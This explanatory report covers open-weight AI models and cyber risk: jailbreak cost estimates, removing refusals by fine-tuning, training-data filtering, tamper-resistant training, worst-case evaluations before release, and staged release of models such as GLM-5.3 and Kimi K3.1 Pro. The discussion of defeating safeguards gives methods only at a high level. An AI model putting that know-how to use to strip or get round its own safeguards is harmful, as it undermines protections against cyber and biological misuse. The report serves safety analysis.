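A developer can use its license to keep some influence over companies that host its model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot requires larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. In principle, that agreement could require them to run a safety classifier. Companies that use the model only internally don't have to sign, and a criminal would ignore the license anyway. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT license, which doesn't give it even this influence.

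Hosting makes strong safeguards possible but does not guarantee them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That is at least 11 times Anthropic's $1,200 estimate for GLM-5.3, although the two figures measure different kinds of work. A Fable 5 jailbreak could also stop working as soon as Anthropic noticed it, while a modified copy of GLM-5.3 keeps working for everyone who has it.

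## What developers of open-weight models do besides refusal training

Some safety measures can still help after someone has removed a model's refusals. A developer can try to keep dangerous skills out of the model. Before publishing the weights, it can also measure how dangerous a determined expert could make the model, or give defenders access.

### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

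Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Moonshot said it did this to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts and ran both on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

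| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Equivalent on a 21-task test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5 | 19 |

The new training raised Kimi K3's score by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the gain. The effect might look larger on a harder test, because the uncut version had little room left to improve. However, the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

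The loss was probably small because the cuts came after pre-training. According to the announcement on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Leaving material out of that later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. The new post-training also covered hundreds of other subjects, including long programming tasks, which probably taught the model some of the skills it needs to write exploits.

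Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 supports this explanation. The company trained the model to find flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended.

Moonshot's percentages don't establish how many tasks the test had, so it is unclear how reliable the comparison is. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks, as the last column of the table shows, but also with 42 or 63. If there were 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer with the cuts, which could easily be chance. If there were 210, it completed 20 fewer, which is unlikely to be chance.

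The scores also don't show whether someone could restore the lost skill by fine-tuning the published weights on the kind of material Moonshot removed. They don't show how much removing that material affected the model's ability to do defensive work or other parts of an attack, such as moving between machines on a network.

An outside test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives some evidence on that last point. AISI ran the model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than its earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do about as well as Claude Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected partners only four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Moonshot's cuts therefore did not prevent the public from getting a model with this level of ability.

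Moonshot reports that it met its narrower aim. The released model scored below DeepSeek's open model, while the uncut version would have scored above it. But this only limits how much danger Moonshot adds, because an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Filtering the pre-training text

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews published attempts to do this.

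The best results come from biology. Two research groups, one led by O'Brien, significantly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons by filtering the training text. O'Brien's filtered models also resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

OpenAI researchers found that one form of training data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues conclude from the evidence so far that filtering out a whole scientific or technical field can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic or a tendency such as toxic language does not. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much text they removed.

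Removing a whole field would be especially damaging in cybersecurity. A model that knows little virology can still be a good assistant for most people, but one that knows little about security would be a worse programmer. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. Moonshot avoided most of this damage by making narrower cuts, which is probably also why the cuts removed so little skill.

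A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien's group found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could answer questions about them when the researchers supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker could similarly give a model public vulnerability reports, or let it search for them. The model might use them less well than one trained in the subject, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

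Mistakes in filtering are also expensive, because a developer may not discover them until the end of a long training run and might then have to retrain the model from scratch. It is unclear whether larger models need stricter filters, since they may be able to work out more from the remaining text.

### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to adapt for harmful purposes. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning is less effective. In another approach, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase specific knowledge from the model.

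These defenses have done much worse in other researchers' tests than in their inventors'. Inventors often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests by others is several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than these numbers suggest because one step usually uses several examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600. But withstanding several hundred steps is still little protection. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although the cost would be higher for the largest models.

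Defenses that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Many were trained against only a narrow range of attacks, and a defense that withstands one kind of change to the weights can fail against another.

Some researchers have tried to teach models false information about dangerous procedures instead. This resembles the honeypots of Simko and colleagues, but it is meant to replace the model's knowledge as well as its answers. Such training has not generalized reliably to new situations. It may work especially poorly in cybersecurity, because an attacker can run the code and see at once that it doesn't work.

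Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more burdensome. A defense that raised the cost for GLM-5.3 a hundredfold, from Anthropic's estimate of $1,200 to $120,000, would deter most lone criminals. An intelligence service could still afford it, and if anyone published the modified weights, lone criminals could use them too.

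### Measuring the worst case before release

OpenAI could not stop people from modifying gpt-oss, so it tried to find out how dangerous a modified version could become. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI researchers made versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They tested these versions instead of relying on the refusals of the version OpenAI planned to release.

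In its study, OpenAI assumes that an attacker will remove the model's refusals and improve its harmful skills. If OpenAI's experts can't make the model dangerous, a less skilled attacker probably can't either.

The researchers compared the modified models with o3, a hosted model whose abilities in both areas OpenAI had rated below High on its risk scale, and with open-weight models already available to download. The comparison with o3 helps show whether the modified models are dangerous in themselves, while the comparison with open-weight models shows how much danger their release would add.

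The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This kind of test gives much better evidence about an open-weight model than a refusal rate does, because it measures what someone could do with the model after removing its refusals. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The main weakness is that the estimate is only as good as the developer's attempt to make the model dangerous. A developer that wants to release the model has a reason not to try too hard, so outside testers should repeat the work where possible.

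Even a thorough estimate can go out of date, because people may find better ways to train the same weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only two months earlier, and further training more than doubled its ExploitBench score. A tester would have had to anticipate that improvement to estimate GLM-5.2's worst case correctly in June. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training effort, but a well-funded government might.

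People can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights, by giving it better search tools or more chances to reason through a problem, and a test from 2025 cannot include tools built in 2026.

Comparisons with other models also go out of date as those models change. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this result as a sign that the alarm over open models might exceed the threat. By the end of September, Anthropic had counted 50 complete exploits by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. The July result was sound for Kimi K3 but a poor guide to open-weight models a few months later.

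Comparing each release with the best existing open model can also hide a large total increase. Suppose ten developers each release a model that solves three percentage points more of a hacking test than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have added 30 points. The same objection applies to Moonshot's aim of not going beyond other open models.

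An old model can also become less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find. A developer should therefore repeat its estimate of the model's risk after release. If the result is bad, the developer can warn defenders and reconsider its plans for the next model, though it can't withdraw the weights.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish its security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that it offered tiered access, starting with a select group of launch partners that it planned to expand. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told them that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

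Releasing a model in stages lets the developer change its plans. If the first users discover a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, the developer can respond before outsiders have copies of the model that it can't recall.

Early access also gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have the same model. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software while access was restricted. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, an initiative to audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work.

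These counts measure how many flaws people found, not how many they fixed. Maintainers still have to write and test a patch, and users have to install it. Two weeks is very little time for that, especially if hundreds of reports arrive at once.

The delay also did not cover every version of the model. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, while those of the full 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 were still unreleased. Flash may be much less capable at exploitation, but people could begin modifying it immediately.

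Z.ai gave some users access to GLM-5.3 before others, but unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted access, its restrictions were designed to be temporary. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to extend the period of partial access. For example, a developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers and let users run the rest. Users could not run the whole model without the developer, but the constant communication would slow the model down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has more than ten thousand times as many.

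### How much risk open weights add

The value of a delay depends on how much the model would add to what attackers can already do. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the abilities available to malicious users, though they also say the same abilities can help defenders. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in an August post linking to GLM-5.3's launch page that open-weight models with near-leading hacking skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

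Nathan Lambert disagreed in an October 2026 essay, "The cyber risk discourse is broken". He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but that existing trends would have sped up rather than the level of risk suddenly changing. He cited the lack of visible harm from GLM-5.3, which had since reached a level similar to that of Mythos.

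Later that month, developers of widely used software disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, and people began to call the period "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. Lambert was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word, because the software industry faced an expensive change in how it works.

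Lambert's best argument is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site and then use the stolen files. A model that makes exploits easier to write may therefore increase actual harm by less than its benchmark scores suggest. The argument is weaker for models that can carry out the other steps too, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on AISI's simulated networks.

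Lambert also calls the warnings about open models a falsifiable prediction of substantial new harm. But some of the warnings were more cautious. Anthropic wrote in April that the effects "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and a month or two without serious harm does not disprove that. It is also hard to say what evidence would confirm or refute the warnings. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities can mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and disclosures alone do not show that open models caused any harm. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reported that security researchers found two of October's most serious flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

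In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written in June, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as meaning that governments no longer believe they can limit powerful hacking models to well-meaning users. If so, restricting any one model can only delay attackers' access to such capabilities, but that delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix software that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

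Open weights also help defenders directly, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach. AISI adds that an organization can rely on such a model without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Open models can also be much cheaper. One long attempt at an AISI network exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the others, but a small security team could afford to run it many times. An attacker could too, so the low price alone does not favor either side.

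How long defenders have to prepare depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Several groups have estimated this lag by comparing an open-weight model with an earlier closed model, or with the closed frontier at an earlier date, that had similar cybersecurity abilities.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed-model comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
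| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

CAISI's estimate agrees with the one from AISI's short tasks, which makes the lower estimate for GLM-5.2 more credible. AISI based its short-task estimate on 70 tasks, with five attempts at each. It treats its figure from the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it tested few networks and a model may get stuck in them through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI also did not tune the open models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on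 cyber* uses Epoch AI's own index, so the longer gap for GLM-5.3 does not necessarily mean that open models fell further behind over the summer.

A two-week delay lengthens a gap of four to seven months by only about 7% to 11%, though a developer could hold back a more dangerous model for longer.

In July, AISI did not know whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while open models had become more capable. Defenders still have about as many months to prepare, but the attackers they are preparing for are much more capable.
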